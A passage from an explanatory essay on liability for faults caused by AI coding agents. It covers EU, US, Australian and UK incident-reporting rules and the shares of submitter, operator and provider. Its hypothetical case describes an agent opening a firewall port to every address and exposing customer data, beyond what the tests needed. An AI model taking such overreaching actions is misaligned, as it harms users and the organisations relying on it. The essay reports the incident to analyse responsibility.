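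In a test with 15 reviewers, those using the new materials identified the correct risk category in 37 of 38 tasks, compared with 15 of 37 without them. In a separate trial, another 15 people used agents to prepare 45 evidence packages, and 41 passed a strict check of their structure. These results show that people can follow the process, but not that it catches more faulty code. The reviewers' task was to recover information about each change, which a well-organised form is almost bound to make easier.

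A rule like this gives contributors fair warning, because someone who must confirm a load test knows before submitting what they will have to answer for. Without the rule, Ana might not learn that the volunteers considered her responsible until services had started crashing.

### The EU's rules on logs and incidents

The detailed record-keeping rules in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. Such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The company that supplies it and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, normally at least six months. Logs kept for six months would have outlasted the 83-day delay in the Medicare case.

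Suppliers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is shorter for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An organisation using the system must tell the supplier immediately if it identifies a serious incident.

Most coding agents fall outside these rules because the Act classifies systems by what they are for. High-risk systems include those used for purposes such as recruitment, education or credit scoring, and AI built into certain regulated products. Writing software isn't one of the listed purposes, and Farrag and Saber found nothing in the classification that would include coding agents as such. An agent intended as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure could still qualify as high-risk. But if an agent only helps write a recruitment system, the recruitment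 system may be high-risk while the agent is not.

The high-risk rules are also not yet in force, because an amending law published in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026. According to the law firm Garrigues, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems with listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The change covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Those sections include the duties on logging and retention and the definition of a high-risk system. Incident reporting is in a different chapter but depends on that definition, so it probably has to wait too.

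Two other European duties could matter sooner. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. If Ana's employer is subject to EU data protection law, it normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator after learning that somebody took customers' data through the open port. This second duty applies whether a person or an agent changed the firewall.

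### US states and Australia

American states have started by regulating the companies that develop models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report such incidents.

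Neither of Ana's faults would trigger California's rule. The incidents it covers involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk, and a week of crashing payment services is unlikely to qualify. Her employer wouldn't have to report in any case, because it uses a model but doesn't develop one.

Australia has come closer to addressing operators. A parliamentary committee on AI tabled its final report on 24 November 2026. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) describes the report's Recommendation 22, under which the law must still be able to hold a person or company accountable when an AI agent carries out a task they would otherwise be responsible for. In Ana's case, that most naturally means her employer, which would have been responsible if a member of staff had opened the port.

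The recommendation isn't law. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the committee made more than 40 recommendations, all of which still need a government response. The government has accepted a separate review's proposal to consider deadlines for incident reporting, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no new duty. OpenAI may not resist a duty to report. After the company apologized over the Medicare portal, its chief strategy officer told the committee that it would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

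Britain is at a similar stage. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists mandatory incident reporting and liability among the gaps in regulation. For now, an operator of an ordinary coding agent has few legal duties that mention agents, though many general duties still apply to its business.

### The person who submits the change

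The simplest rule is that whoever submits a change answers for it, however they produced it. That person can read the code, run the tests and decide not to submit. As under the kernel's rule, maintainers know whom to contact. The rule also discourages people from sending volunteers code without reading it first, because they can't blame the agent if the code fails.

Making the submitter answer for a change works well when they have time to understand it and are free to reject it, but badly when a company expects an employee to approve thousands of lines a day. The employee's signature then protects the company but does little to protect anyone else, which is how a moral crumple zone forms. Projects could limit the size of changes, since a person can reasonably answer for 200 lines but probably not for 8,000.

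The rule also applies only when somebody has submitted something. An agent can open a pull request without the person who requested it seeing the code, and a change to a cloud account may involve no submission.

### The operator

An operator chooses the agent's permissions, writes its standing instructions and can shut it down. It usually has more money than the requester and can change its procedures after a fault. Holding the operator responsible therefore gives the organisation that controls most of the risk a reason to reduce that risk. Neely describes a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an agent had permission to issue refunds under $25. The agent issued an $18 refund, but a limit outside the model blocked one for $40. Ana's employer could have used a similar limit to stop its agent from opening a port to the whole internet.

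In some areas, regulators already expect operators to answer for what their agents do. The UK's data protection regulator said in October that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). GitHub's terms similarly make the owner of an account used by software responsible for what the software does.

Operators don't fully control their agents. A provider can update the harness or the model without asking, and an operator may be unable to predict what the agent will do next. Philosophers call one version of this problem a responsibility gap, in which nobody could have foreseen the machine's behaviour well enough to deserve the blame. The gap is less of a problem for legal liability than for blame. Employers often have to pay for harm their staff cause at work, even if they couldn't have predicted it, because they chose to run the business and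 can insure against the risk. That argument is weaker for a volunteer running an agent at home, who earns nothing from it and may have no insurance.

An operator may also want to show that it took care, for example by testing the agent before using it. It then has to prove that the tests covered the configuration that later failed. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) distinguishes tracing a release from showing that the evidence available at the time justified it. Azarang describes a case in which a company released an AI system based on 14 test records, all of which had an empty field where the company should have identified what it tested.

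Such records are hard to get without extra work. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for releasing software and AI systems and found none that recorded a hash of the full configuration by default. Sixteen of the 27 platforms for models and agents recorded version numbers, but paired them with labels that somebody could later reassign to a different version. An operator relying on those defaults might be unable to prove what it had tested, even if it had tested thoroughly.

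### A share for the provider

Providers control the parts of an agent that operators can't inspect, and they see faults across many customers. If a harness update causes agents to make unsafe firewall changes, the provider can fix it once for everyone, but a provider that pays for none of the damage has less reason to do so quickly. The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deploying organisations, which are often less powerful and less able to spot risks. It calls for responsibility for preventing harm to fall on those best placed to prevent it.

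Australia may go beyond civil liability. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports that the government plans enforceable duties for companies developing the most advanced AI. The government is also considering making it a crime for these companies not to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models.

Providers can fairly say that they don't know what each customer has authorised. Opening a port might be a disaster at one company and exactly what another asked for. A customer can also give the agent too many permissions or remove a warning from its instructions. If providers had to pay for every resulting fault, they might restrict useful features or stop serving small customers whose fees don't cover the risk.

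That is a good argument against making the provider pay for everything, but a weak one against sharing the cost. A provider could answer for defects in its model, harness and built-in instructions, while the operator answers for what it added or switched off. OpenAI's conditional protection for business customers already divides risk in roughly this way. Dividing responsibility after an incident would require the configuration records described earlier, and the provider often holds the most important ones. A fair rule would therefore need to prevent a provider from avoiding its share by refusing to produce those records.

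### The three positions in Ana's case

| Who answers? | Faulty library code | Open firewall |
|---|---|---|
| The submitter | Ana, if she agreed to review and submit the code | Nobody, because no person submitted the change |
| The operator | Ana's employer | Ana's employer |
| The operator and provider together | Her employer, plus the provider if its model or harness was defective | Mainly her employer, plus the provider if one of its safeguards failed |

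The first position depends on the library's rules for contributors. Under a rule like the kernel's, Ana would have had to read the agent's code and sign off on it, and the volunteers could reasonably expect her to explain the fault. Without such a rule, she may never have seen the result of the update she asked for. Her name in the co-author line shows that she started the task, which is a poor reason to blame her for how the agent did it. The volunteer who merged the code had a chance to read it but was unpaid, and most open-source licences disclaim any warranty.

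Ana's employer bears the most responsibility for the firewall change. Its platform team gave every run permission to change network rules, and somebody edited the instructions so that the agent no longer had to ask first. Ana had no part in either decision. If the company tested the agent on Thursday, those results don't excuse what happened on Monday, because the instructions were changed on Friday. The person who made that edit may have to answer for it inside the company, and so may whoever allowed one person to make such an edit without review.

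The provider's share is harder to settle. The agent chose badly, even under the new instructions, when it opened the port to every address although the tests needed only one. If the provider had promised a safeguard against exposing databases to the internet, and the employer had left it on, the provider should bear part of the cost. The provider should also share the cost of the library code change if its records showed that a recent harness update had caused similar faults for other customers. Otherwise the employer should be held responsible first for both changes, because it chose to run the agent and set the agent's limits.

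The engineer whose service crashed may still get nothing. The engineer's company has no contract with Ana's employer or the provider, and it installed the library under a licence that probably rules out a claim against the volunteers. The company could sue for negligence, but courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by strangers. In Bovens's terms, the engineer may have found the right actor but have no forum that can make it answer.
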